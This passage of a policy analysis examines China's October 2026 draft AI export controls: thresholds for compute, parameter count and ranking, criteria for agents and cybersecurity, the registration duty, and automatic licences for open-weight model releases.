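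The release of K3 reveals little about how Beijing would treat more dangerous models. An open model that could do what Mythos does would be a much harder test. Webster suggests several reasons for Beijing's calm. Attackers need expertise and computing power as well as a model, and China was already vulnerable to hacking by hostile states. Identity checks and surveillance would make it hard for dissidents to use a model against the Party. And because Chinese labs are some months behind US ones, officials can expect Americans to meet any new danger first. This last reason depends on Chinese labs staying behind, and the British figures suggest that the gap is shrinking.

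K3's release on 27 July is strong evidence only that Beijing was not yet enforcing a general ban on open models of K3's ability. It does not show that the talks had failed. Two of Reuters' sources had said that restrictions might apply only to future models, so K3 could have come out even if officials were still drafting a rule for its successors.

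## The October 2026 draft export list and its thresholds

On 16 October 2026, about three months after Reuters reported on its talks with AI companies, MOFCOM published a draft export list with numerical thresholds, which TC260's frameworks had lacked. Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), issued jointly with MOST, proposes adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. One item would require an export licence for a large model's core technology if the model meets a threshold for size (as Kimi K3 does) or training compute, or ranks among the world's ten best. The draft excludes technology that is already public, and MOFCOM plans to grant automatic licences for new open releases. As described, the item would bring the largest open models into a licensing system without stopping their release.

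The public could comment until 15 November. The commentary site Token Runner, which read the announcement and its annex for *Beijing's Turn* (2026), had found no amended draft or final catalogue by 28 October.

### What the AI items cover

The announcement groups the 23 AI technologies under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Codes ending in J mark prohibited items and codes ending in X restricted ones. These are the main entries:

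| Subject | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service (266501J) | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of models that meet any of three tests (266504X) |
| Agents | High-performance agents built specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Planning, teamwork and tool use above set levels (266505X) |
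| Cybersecurity | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |
| Chips | None | Design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below; advanced packaging (266506X) |
| Clusters | None | Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards (266507X) |

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists 3D flash memory design and voiceprint recognition among the restricted technologies. One code can cover several technologies, so 23 is probably the number of technologies, not codes.

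In published answers (2026), a MOFCOM spokesperson treats the open-source release of AI technology as a technology export that qualifies for automatic licences. So in MOFCOM's view, posting weights on a public website is an export, even though MOFCOM excludes products made with the listed technologies and published weights might seem to be such a product. The spokesperson's general test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad meets this test, but selling access through an API, an app or a website does not, because the weights stay with the provider.

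The spokesperson also excludes "lightweight" versions that run on users' own devices, although their weights leave the country. That exception makes more sense if MOFCOM mainly wants to keep the most valuable versions of a model in China.

Work on the list began in the first half of 2026, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article by the CCTV-run commentary account. Research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies took part. Two lawyers who joined the discussions said the drafters had continued to adjust some of the AI criteria since a version written a few months earlier, to keep up with the industry. The article's account fits Reuters' report of the June meetings but does not confirm what officials said there.

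### Three tests for large models

Item 266504X applies to a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP).
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its ability has reached a "globally leading level" (达到全球领先水平).

Token Runner reports that a note in the annex defines the last phrase as ranking in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. 荣's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the magazine South Reviews, gives the same three conditions. The word "evaluations" suggests test scores and leaderboards. It is less clear whether a model could qualify by popularity, such as by handling more traffic than its rivals on OpenRouter.

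As South Reviews gives it, the parameter test is "参数量≥20000亿", a parameter count of at least 2,000 billion. It does not specify total or active parameters, an ambiguity that could have mattered a great deal. Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a few of the network's many specialised parts work on each token, so the number of active parameters is much smaller than the total. Rednote-hilab's *dots.llm1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Chinese model with 142 billion parameters, of which 14 billion are active for any token.

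The drafters almost certainly meant total parameters. South Reviews puts Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above the 2-trillion-parameter threshold, and K3's 2.8 trillion is a total. A limit of 2 trillion active parameters would also be nearly redundant with the 10^26 FLOP threshold, because a model that size would pass it after about 8 trillion tokens of training. dots.llm1, a far smaller model, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens.

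### Estimating training compute

Developers and regulators can estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per active parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations and so adds four more. The formula leaves out inactive parameters because they add almost no computation for that token.

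Take a model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about an eleventh of the draft's limit of 10^26 FLOP. To reach the limit, the developer would need to train the same model on about 333 trillion tokens, or train a model with about 556 billion active parameters on the same number of tokens. The formula gives 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP for dots.llm1, less than a hundredth of the limit.

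By the same arithmetic, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the biggest Chinese models, are probably below the compute threshold, unless their developers used a lot of compute on training that the formula does not capture. With 30 trillion training tokens, K3 would have to activate about 20% of its parameters for each token to reach the threshold, and V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 35%. Dots.llm1 activates 10%, and larger mixture-of-experts models tend to activate a smaller share. Even at 10%, K3 would need about 60 trillion tokens and V4-Pro about 104 trillion.

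One such use of computing power is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from those that succeed. A company might also run a large model for months to write training material for a smaller one, or start from weights that another company has already trained. A strict count would include some of this computation that a lenient one would leave out. The short condition in South Reviews, "计算量≥10^26次浮点运算" (computation of at least 10^26 floating-point operations), does not specify which method applies, so two honest companies could report different totals for similar models.

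### Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and dots.llm1

| Model | Training compute | Total parameters | Global top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Probably below 10^26 | 2.8 trillion: **meets the test** | Depends on the ranking; first for front-end coding in July |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Probably below 10^26 | 1.6 trillion: below | **Meets the test**, according to South Reviews |
| dots.llm1 | About 9.4 × 10^23: below | 142 billion: below | Almost certainly outside |

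K3 meets the item's criteria on size alone. V4-Pro meets them only because of its ranking, so it could drop out of the restricted class as competitors publish better models. When Dots.llm1 came out in June 2025, it performed about as well as Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-72B, and it is far from meeting any of the criteria.

The developers have already published the weights of all three models, so those weights would not need a licence, but later models might. If Moonshot trained a successor as big as K3, it would need a licence to publish it, even if the successor performed worse. If DeepSeek enlarged its largest model by less than a quarter, the new model would stay under the size limit but could still need a licence because of its ranking. Small models like dots.llm1 could be exported without a licence unless another item on the list applied to them.

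Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, for example, is a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters. Because Baidu has not published its weights, the exclusion for public technology would not apply. Under the draft item, Baidu could go on selling access to the model abroad through an API, but it would need a licence to install the model in a foreign customer's data centre.

Headlines simplified the tests. The subheading of *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the business magazine Caixin (财新), mentions only models above 2 trillion parameters. A reader who stopped there would think V4-Pro was too small for the item to cover.

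### Core data and important data

Two items depend on the model's training data. The draft would prohibit exporting large models trained on China's core data and then offered as a service, and restrict exporting those trained on important data. Yuyuan Tantian stresses that both controls would apply regardless of the model's size.

The terms "core data" and "important data" come from China's data laws. Core data concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is a wider class of data whose leak or destruction could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Text from ordinary public websites would not normally qualify as either, but detailed records from a power grid might.

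In the draft list, "core" and "important" describe the data a model was trained on. A weak model that a ministry had trained on core data could fall under the ban, while K3 would not if Moonshot had used only ordinary data. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry portal, obscures this distinction in Global Times by saying that "core large models" are prohibited and "important large models" restricted, which sounds like a ranking of models by power.

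It makes sense to treat core-data models separately because models can memorise parts of their training material, and users can sometimes extract it. Nobody can block such attempts once the weights are public. The ban on these models may also cover hosted access, because the spokesperson mentioned only restricted models, not prohibited ones, when excluding APIs and apps.

For most open-weight developers, these items should matter less than the three tests, since labs can avoid sensitive datasets. The risk is greater for a company that trains a model for a state client and then wants to publish a version of it. The company would have to know how officials had classified the client's data, and deleting the files would not remove what the model had learned from them.

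### Agents

The agent criteria are far more detailed than those for models. South Reviews lists three abilities, any one of which would make an agent technology restricted:

- **Planning:** it can break a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing the task and 90% success on the subtasks.
- **Teamwork:** it supports at least 60 agents working together, which agree at least 85% of the time and take no more than twice as long as a single agent.
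- **Tool use:** it supports at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when it combines three or more.

These figures leave room for dispute because the result depends on which tasks the tester chooses. They are also easier to meet than they seem. If an agent succeeds on each subtask 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it completes all 20 in only about 12% of attempts, so many commercial agents might qualify. South Reviews names the productivity agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai as candidates if the companies transfer the technology abroad.

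Another restricted class covers fast decision systems. It includes only systems that can plan 20 steps ahead or run 10 agents at once, control at least 10 units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds, and beat 90% of people on standard game benchmarks. South Reviews says these systems have military relevance, but notes that the engines behind game-playing systems at NetEase and Tencent could also qualify.

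An agent's intended use can move its technology from restricted to prohibited. The draft would ban the export of an agent's technology if the agent reaches the performance levels in 266505X and is built specifically or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work.

Much of an agent's skill now comes from the model itself, because developers train models to plan and use tools. The rest comes from software that stores the model's notes and runs its commands. A lab that published weights trained for long tasks might therefore need to check whether the agent item covers them, even if the model met none of the three tests for large models. A lab that published its training software along with the weights, as Moonshot did with parts of its own, might also have to check the item on large clusters.

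### Malicious code and software flaws

The draft comes closest to controlling dangerous abilities directly in its two cybersecurity entries. MOFCOM proposes to prohibit the export of technology for "AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code", where mutation means rewriting harmful software so that security programs no longer recognise it. It also proposes to restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws.

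The spokesperson explained the ban by citing attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, and added that non-state groups or malicious organisations could endanger national and global security if they obtained such technology. The restrictions on finding vulnerabilities are milder, presumably because defenders need this capability to repair their own systems.

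A general model can do both jobs to some degree. K3 attacked simulated company networks in the British and American tests, and any model that writes good software can write some harmful software. If the prohibited entry covered every model with this skill, most open frontier releases from China would become illegal, whatever MOFCOM intended for open source.

The stated reason for the ban gives this broad reading some support, because publishing a model's weights makes them available to the non-state groups that worry the spokesperson. The ban on agents covers only those built "specifically or mainly" for sensitive work, but this entry's title doesn't include that phrase. MOFCOM also says that most of the 40 technologies have specific technical indicators, which implies that some don't.

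The narrower reading is much more likely, because the broad one would make much of the rest of the draft pointless. The draft lists powerful general models separately, in the restricted class. MOFCOM also promises automatic licences for open releases, which would have little use if the ban already covered nearly every strong model. "Generation and mutation" sounds more like a purpose-built attack system, or the methods for building one. The final catalogue would still be clearer if it included the purpose test from the agent item.

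If the laboratory in Hangzhou published a general model that happened to write good attack code, it would probably have to consider the restricted items but not the ban. If a security company then fine-tuned the model to produce disguised malware, the ban would clearly apply to exporting the result. A general model whose developer has deliberately trained it on thousands of hacking exercises and advertises the scores is a harder case, because the company could call it a tool for defenders while officials could call it a weapon.

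The entry on flaw-finding raises the same problem, with less severe consequences. An official who read it broadly could require a licence for a small coding model that met none of the three tests. Under MOFCOM's current plan, the developer could then get an automatic licence for open release. The entry would become much more restrictive if MOFCOM later began reviewing such releases one by one.

China's separate export control rules might also apply. The notice that issued the current export catalogue in December 2023 places technologies with both civilian and military uses under those rules. Officials who regarded a hacking model as a dual-use item could therefore act without relying on the new entries.

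MOFCOM's explanation of the AI items does not mention help with biological or chemical weapons. The biomedical part of the draft prohibits exports of some laboratory technology involving disease-causing microbes, but a language model that could guide someone through the work would need a licence only if it met one of the general tests or another listed criterion. Huang Li's proposed negative list would explicitly bar the release of such a model.

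### Technology that is already public

The draft does not cover AI technology that has already entered the "public domain" (公共领域) through open source, academic papers or other means. Unlike in copyright law, the term here includes technology that someone still owns. South Reviews expects the published versions of K3 and Qwen3.8-Max to be exempt, along with V4-Pro, even though Moonshot still owns rights in K3 and sets conditions on its commercial use.

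This exclusion protects the companies in Berlin and elsewhere that already use Chinese models, since they need no Chinese permission to keep their copies.

However, a developer can't rely on the exclusion when it first uploads a model, because the technology isn't public until then. Token Runner likewise treats models already published as outside the draft, and new open releases as covered by it but eligible for automatic licences.

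Publishing parts of a model may exempt only those parts from export controls. Item 266504X covers a large model's core technology, which can include training methods and code as well as weights. Moonshot has published K3's weights and some of its training software, but presumably kept other parts private. If it sold those parts to a foreign partner, it would have trouble arguing that they were exempt because K3 was already public.

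Modified models are harder to classify. Suppose the company in Shenzhen downloads K3, fine-tunes it for medical questions and sends the new weights to a hospital in Singapore. Read literally, the draft might require a licence because the new file has 2.8 trillion parameters and has not been published, even though the base model is public and the changes may be tiny. A sensible regulator would ask whether the changes themselves contain restricted technology. If the firm in Berlin made the same changes in Germany, it would not need to consider a licence because nothing would leave China.

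The exclusion also gives developers a reason to publish sooner. Weights that are already public should stay outside the catalogue even if MOFCOM later tightens licensing for new releases, so a lab that fears stricter rules could keep its model on the foreign market by uploading it before they take effect.

### The American origin of 10^26

The United States used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP before China did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers to report on models trained with more compute than that. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts GPT-4 and its contemporaries at around 10^25 FLOP. The American threshold was therefore about ten times the compute of the leading models of the time, and officials could expect it to cover the next generation.

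In January 2025 the US Commerce Department moved from reporting requirements to export controls with a new rule. *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a digest of the rule by the Chinese research institute 赛迪智库, explains that it controlled the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models but did not cover open-weight ones. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

The MOFCOM spokesperson did not explain the choice of 10^26, but the drafters very probably took it from these American precedents. On paper, China's draft is stricter on open models than the US rule, which Washington dropped. The US rule did not restrict published weights, whereas China's draft would require a licence for a new open release above the threshold, even if officials granted it immediately.

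The 10^26 threshold also suits China less well, because Chinese developers have had less access to advanced chips than American labs and have had to get more from less computing power. If K3 and V4-Pro are both below 10^26, the compute test currently adds little to the other two tests. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would be much closer to the compute used to train today's large Chinese models. The example with 50 billion active parameters reaches 90% of it.

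### Size and rank as measures of danger

Yuyuan Tantian defends the numerical criteria by arguing that companies need clear, objective standards. The criteria do let a lab plan for a licence months ahead, because it knows its parameter count and can estimate its compute before training starts. Outsiders can also count the parameters in a published model file, which makes it hard for a company to lie about the model's size.

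Neither number measures what a model can do. Training compute is closer to a measure of investment. Better data or methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold lets through increasingly dangerous models as techniques improve. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model gains some of the large one's skill, but its compute total may include none of the compute used to train the large one.

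The parameter limit is even easier to avoid. A company could design its next model with 1.9 trillion parameters and lose very little. The limit also covers the models that are hardest to misuse casually. A compact model that was nearly as good at hacking would fall below the limit but be useful to many more criminals.

A top-ten test is at least based on results, and MOFCOM doesn't have to revise a number every year as the field advances. But a model can fall in rank without becoming less dangerous. If ten better models appear in the spring, a Chinese model that was restricted in the winter becomes exportable, though its capabilities haven't changed. Progress by US companies would loosen China's controls in the same way, and if they filled all ten places, no Chinese model would meet the test, however capable it was.

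The test would also be awkward to apply to open releases, because a new model often has no public ranking until people can use it. K3 had time to appear on leaderboards because Moonshot offered hosted access first. If a lab uploaded the weights on launch day, the model might have no rank when exported. A lab could also decline to submit its model for evaluation, although it would lose publicity. Officials would have to decide which evaluations count as mainstream, whether first place in a narrow field such as front-end coding is enough, and whether three versions of one model take up one place or three.

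The ranking makes more sense as a way to protect valuable technology. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted by Global Times, says updating the catalogue helps stop others from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge technologies. MOFCOM promises to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. That policy is reasonable for trade secrets but less reassuring for hacking tools, which can still do harm after better ones come out. South Reviews says Meta's attempt to buy Manus gave the controls an important push, which also suggests concern about losing know-how.

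MOFCOM could have tested for danger more directly. Yuyuan Tantian itself argues that safety testing costs far less than training a frontier model, so many research institutes and government departments could do it. If so, officials could measure how well a model attacks a simulated network before deciding how to treat its release. The three tests in item 266504X don't require any such measurement. A small model trained to break into computers could fall outside all three, and only a broad reading of the two cybersecurity entries would cover it.

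## Export registration and automatic licences for open releases

Announcement No. 48 proposes additions to the export catalogue, including thresholds for large models, and imposes a binding duty to register before exporting any of the proposed technologies. The duty began on 16 October 2026, the day MOFCOM and MOST published the announcement, and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A developer therefore probably has to register before publishing the weights of a model above the thresholds. Under the revised catalogue it would need a licence, which MOFCOM promises to grant almost on request.

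### What is in force and what is still a draft

MOFCOM invited comments until 15 November on the technologies covered, the numerical criteria, the controls and the "convenience measures", which include automatic licences. All of these could therefore change. There has been no public sign of a final catalogue, an amended draft or published comments since Token Runner's check in late October. The registration duty presumably still applies in early December. Announcement No. 48 sets no end date for it, so a measure the ministries call temporary could last a long time if they are slow to finish the catalogue.

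The only known changes came before publication. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei of Beijing Dacheng Law Offices, the two lawyers who took part in the consultations, said the published version reflected many of the concerns companies had raised, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), a report by the technology site The Next Web. The report does not specify which concerns. The promise of automatic licences for open releases may be one result of the consultations, since many of China's leading AI companies publish weights.

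The registration duty had a more immediate effect than the draft list, although early coverage focused on the list. Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics, quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), said that companies had to register at once, even for exports already under way. He added that an export control is usually not an export ban.

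### Registering an open release

If the laboratory in Hangzhou had trained a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, above the draft's limit of 2 trillion, and wanted to post the weights on Hugging Face, it would first have to decide whether its technology is on the draft list. The MOFCOM spokesperson leaves this judgement to exporters and invites them to consult the two ministries if they have difficulty. A lab can easily count its parameters. But if its model were smaller and might be among the world's ten best, it would have to guess how officials read the rankings, and registering would be the safer choice.

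The lab must then check whether its plan is one of the four situations that require registration:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad, for example by assigning intellectual property;
- licensing technology in China for use abroad;
- a change that makes a foreign entity the owner or actual controller of technology in China;
- any other situation for which MOFCOM explicitly requires registration, by notice or similar means.

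None of the categories explicitly covers open release. The second fits best, because an open licence gives everyone, including people abroad, permission to use the model. The spokesperson also treats open-sourcing as a form of technology export when discussing licences. A lab could still object that the drafters had in mind an agreement with a particular foreign company, but MOFCOM could settle any doubt by using the fourth category.

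Posting the weights only on a Chinese site such as ModelScope would probably not avoid the duty. The spokesperson refers to open-sourcing in general and makes no exception for files hosted in China, which people abroad can usually download.

The lab registers through MOFCOM's online system for technology trade. It provides basic information about the exporter and the recipient, the destination country or region, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the export. These fields suit a sale to a known buyer, such as a company in Singapore, but an open release has no specific recipient or destination, its use is unknown and its price is usually zero. Exporters can combine several technologies for one recipient in a single form but should otherwise generally file separately, which makes little sense for a public download. A state-linked account reports that DeepSeek and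 MiniMax have registered open releases. If they have, officials must have found some way to handle these problems.

The lab has to register before the export, but the announcement sets no waiting period, so the rule, read literally, would let it register and upload the weights on the same day. The announcement requires no safety test, sets no grounds for refusal and does not mention approval. The rule therefore counts as registration, the second of the five steps on the scale of restriction.

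Even so, it gives officials formal notice before each major upload, which they lacked when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The spokesperson says the registrations will help the ministries understand demand for exports, improve their management and prevent potential risks. If the ministries only wanted statistics, they could ask for them after the release. Advance notice lets an official who is worried about a model call the company while the weights are still private.

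The announcement also gives MOFCOM information about exports it intends to ban. Global Times counts 14 technologies on the proposed prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list, and the registration duty covers all 40. Until the catalogue changes, the announcement itself requires only registration, even for the 14 on the prohibited list. A company would be unwise to take this as permission, because the Foreign Trade Law has long allowed MOFCOM, with State Council approval, to temporarily restrict or ban the export of a particular technology that the catalogue does not list.

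### What happens to a lab that doesn't register

The announcement includes no penalty for failing to register. Under the Foreign Trade Law, people who export prohibited technology, or restricted technology without a licence, can face confiscation of their earnings, fines and, in serious cases, prosecution. But those penalties apply only to prohibited or restricted technology, and the new items are so far only proposals. A lab that skipped registration would be disobeying a binding notice, and officials might punish it under a general provision, but it is unclear which one or how large a fine could be.

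Most companies will probably register anyway. The form takes little effort, and a company that ignored it would later have to ask the same ministry for licences. It would also risk its standing with the other state bodies it depends on.

### The ordinary licence for restricted technology

Once the revised catalogue takes effect, the lab's model would be restricted technology. The usual route for exporting such technology comes from the Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export, which have applied since 2002. They set out two rounds of review:

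1. The exporter applies to the commerce authorities before negotiating in earnest with a foreign partner.
2. Commerce and science officials review the proposed export and decide within 30 working days. If they agree, the exporter receives a letter of intent.
3. The exporter may now hold substantive negotiations and sign a contract.
4. It submits the contract and supporting documents. Officials check that the contract is genuine and decide within 15 working days whether to issue the licence.
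5. The contract takes effect on the day officials issue the licence.

The two reviews can take 45 working days, or nine weeks, plus the time the parties spend negotiating. By comparison, Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it. The licence is discretionary because officials can refuse it at either stage.

The ordinary licensing procedure is designed for exports with a foreign partner and a signed contract, and a lab that posts weights for everyone has neither. This is a more basic problem for open-weight labs than long delays. If MOFCOM withdrew the promise of automatic licences and applied the ordinary procedure unchanged, a lab might be unable even to complete an application. An open release above the thresholds would then be close to impossible, although the catalogue would still list the technology as restricted rather than prohibited.

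The licence requirement is also harder to enforce for open releases than for sales. In his answers on solar technology, the spokesperson says that exporters need the certificate to deal with foreign exchange authorities, banks, tax offices and customs. These checks make it hard to complete a normal technology sale without a licence. A free upload does not go through customs or bring in foreign payment, so nobody would routinely ask to see the certificate. Officials would have to compare new models on Hugging Face with their own records, which is easy for the few largest models but harder for small ones that fall under the agent or cybersecurity items.

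### The automatic licence for open releases

MOFCOM plans to spare open releases this procedure. According to the spokesperson, AI technology exported through open-sourcing would qualify for "automatic licences and other convenience measures" (自动许可等便利措施), with the aim of "basically" achieving 即报即出, roughly "report and export at once". The same treatment would apply when Chinese companies build and run their own computing centres abroad, have chips manufactured abroad, do joint research using foreign resources, or help write international standards.

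| | Registration | Automatic licence | Ordinary licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status for large models | In force since 16 October 2026 | Proposed | Proposed; the procedure already exists for other technologies |
| What the exporter does | Fills in an online form | Applies, by a procedure not yet explained | Applies, negotiates, signs a contract and applies again |
| Time officials may take | None stated | Almost none, according to MOFCOM | 30 working days, then 15 |
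| Power to refuse | None stated | Not explained | Yes, at both stages |

The last row matters most. Chinese trade law has long used automatic licences to monitor some freely traded goods, and officials must grant the licence when a trader applies properly. If MOFCOM copied this scheme, an open-weight lab would have a right to its licence. But the existing scheme covers freely traded goods, whereas the draft would classify the largest AI models as restricted technology, which officials may refuse to license. The spokesperson does not explain whether officials would have to approve an open release or would only intend to.

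The word "basically" leaves room for exceptions, such as a model that had just set a record in hacking tests, which an official might examine more closely. "Other convenience measures" is vaguer and could mean a shorter form or a faster review. The final rules could settle the matter by specifying the documents a lab must submit, a deadline for the decision and any grounds for refusal.

An automatic licence also does little to prevent technology from escaping control or spreading improperly, which the spokesperson describes as an aim of the controls. A licence granted on request cannot stop developers from publishing weights, which spreads a model as widely as possible. It would give the ministry a record of who published what. Unless officials also test the models, the licence should be seen as a way to monitor open releases and keep the option of controlling them.

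### Why hosted access is outside the rules

Hosted access is not a technology export under the spokesperson's test because the weights never leave the developer's servers. Because the developer controls those servers, the Chinese government can still order it to cut off foreign users, as the US government in effect did with Anthropic's models in June. If a company in Berlin has the weights on its own machines, neither the developer nor the Chinese government can do much to stop it from using them.

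AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) drew the same line between API access and deployment abroad in its first report on the draft. The spokesperson's answers allow a finer classification for a model that meets the thresholds:

| How people abroad use the model | Treatment once the catalogue takes effect |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software service | Not a technology export |
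| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
| Weights on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Export; may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Weights in a foreign customer's data centre | Export; presumably needs an ordinary licence |
| Weights newly published for anyone | Export; automatic licence |
| Weights already public | Outside the rules |

A Chinese company that sells hosted access may still need a licence if it runs the model abroad, for example on servers in Frankfurt to give European customers faster service. Selling the service would not be an export, but moving the weights to Frankfurt would be. The spokesperson says that deployment on a company's own overseas cloud "may" qualify for an automatic licence because the risks are relatively controllable. He does not use "may" when he discusses open-sourcing, so the promise is firmer, on paper,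 for open releases.

The draft therefore treats a private transfer more strictly than a public one. If the Hangzhou lab wanted to install its new model in one German bank, under a contract that forbade copying, it would probably need an ordinary licence and might wait nine weeks. If it published the same weights for the whole world, including the bank, it would get a licence almost at once. This is backwards as a way to keep a dangerous model out of the wrong hands, but it makes more sense as industrial policy. Open releases spread Chinese technology and attract developers to it, while a private sale could give one foreign buyer valuable technology, along with the training methods and engineering help that such deals often include.

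The draft also gives developers a reason to publish, because a lab with a foreign customer that does not want to wait could release the weights openly and charge for support. Companies that depend on selling exclusive access would lose too much by doing this, but for a lab that already planned an open release, the draft makes publication the easiest way to put its model on foreign servers.

Hosted access can also transfer some of a model's abilities, because a foreign developer can collect thousands of the model's answers and train another model on them. The spokesperson's test does not cover this, because no weights or training methods leave China. A rule that did cover it would have to restrict ordinary API sales.

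### The DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, the CCTV-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and the Shanghai developer MiniMax had completed registration and, in The Next Web's translation, "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". This is the only known example of the new duty in practice. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, and The Next Web did not independently verify the report.

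If the statement is true, the companies registered in at most four full working days, since MOFCOM published the announcement on a Friday afternoon and the post appeared late the following Thursday. The statement would also confirm that officials expect labs to register open releases, although none of the four situations mentions such releases.

The Next Web's report does not name the models, so it is unclear whether the companies registered new open releases, private licences for foreign customers, or both. The draft did not cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro's published weights. Registration also does not prove that a model met one of the thresholds, since a cautious company might register a borderline model. Nothing is known about companies that may have applied and were still waiting.

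The word "rights" is the most puzzling part, because under the announcement a company that registers only informs the ministry and receives nothing in return. It already had the right to publish its model, and the text does not suspend that right until officials approve. Yuyuan Tantian may have used the word loosely to reassure foreign users. Or officials may be reviewing registrations and telling companies when they can publish, in which case the temporary duty already works like a licence. Either company could help settle this by saying what it received and whether it had to wait.

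Some headlines went further and described the registrations as clearance to go abroad. But *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an explainer in India's Economic Times, notes that people outside China could already use DeepSeek's models.

The choice of companies suited Beijing, because DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese open-weight developer and its quick registration was the best available answer to fears of a ban. The next day Yuyuan Tantian reported that internet users overseas were urging other Chinese open-source developers to do the same. The two successful registrations, which state media chose to publicise, are evidence that MOFCOM wanted to be seen allowing open releases, but they are little guide to how it would handle a model that worried it.

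### TikTok and Manus: how much discretion the state keeps

Beijing has used the export catalogue in a dispute over a single company before. On 28 August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business, MOFCOM and MOST revised the catalogue with immediate effect. The revision restricted exports of several technologies, including one for recommending personalised content based on data analysis, which described TikTok's algorithm well. Cui Fan, the trade professor who defended the 2026 draft in Global Times, told the state news agency Xinhua at the time that ByteDance should consider whether to suspend its sale talks. ByteDance said it would comply and applied for a licence in September, and the sale stalled.

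The government later changed its mind about a TikTok deal without having to remove the entry from the catalogue. After trade talks with the United States in Madrid in September 2025, a senior CAC official said the government would review and approve the technology exports and intellectual property licences involved in the deal. A joint venture with outside investors took over TikTok's US business in January 2026.

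Under a restricted entry, open-weight developers would depend on case-by-case government decisions, which foreign policy can influence. The 2026 draft came during a fragile truce in the trade war with the United States. Wendy Cutler, a trade policy specialist quoted by China Money Network, warned that the United States might retaliate with its own restrictions. If the dispute worsened, MOFCOM could delay licences for models that American companies rely on. But a threat to withhold future open models would be weaker than the threat to withhold TikTok's algorithm, because American users would keep every model already published and Chinese labs would lose customers to competitors.

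China revoked Meta's agreed purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, even though the catalogue had no entry for advanced agents. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, dates the order to 27 April 2026, almost six months before MOFCOM proposed its criteria for agents. The state planning agency issued the order, so Beijing could use its control of investment to intervene despite the gap in the trade rules.

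Announcement No. 48 narrows that gap. A company must now register if a foreign entity becomes the owner or actual controller of listed technology in China. That would cover a purchase like Meta's, at least if the technology had not already left the country. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted by China Money Network, says the duty reaches beyond traditional technology transfers and could affect cross-border investments, intellectual property deals and company sales. In April the law firm Han Kun had already noted a shift in this direction. 刘, 蒋 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 企业出海（三）*, write that since 2025 regulators have increasingly judged AI deals by their substance rather than their form, and no longer consider only changes of ownership.

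The two cases involved buyers, money and control of a company, so they don't show that Beijing would object to a lab giving its model away. Officials could still be more cautious about an open release, because they can't recall published weights. By contrast, the government could tell Meta to undo its purchase months after the companies had agreed on it, and it could let ByteDance wait five years. If officials want to use their discretion over an open model, they have to do so before the upload, and registration gives them the notice they need.

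### Whether the door is closing

Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad conclude in the title of their 29 October brief for Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* that the new controls are "not the end of open weight". In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, Vivek Chilukuri sees the draft as a sign of a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models. These views are partly compatible, since a government can begin to change its policy without ending open release.

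The draft text supports Wagner and Lindblad's view. MOFCOM excludes technology that is already public, offers new open releases its fastest procedure and lists support for open source among its reasons for the design of the AI controls. It also treats publishing a model less strictly than selling it to a single foreign customer. If the ministry wanted to stop labs from publishing their best models, it could have left out the promise of automatic licences and relied on the ordinary procedure, which open releases can hardly satisfy. It could also have extended the proposed ban on models trained on core data to every model above the thresholds.

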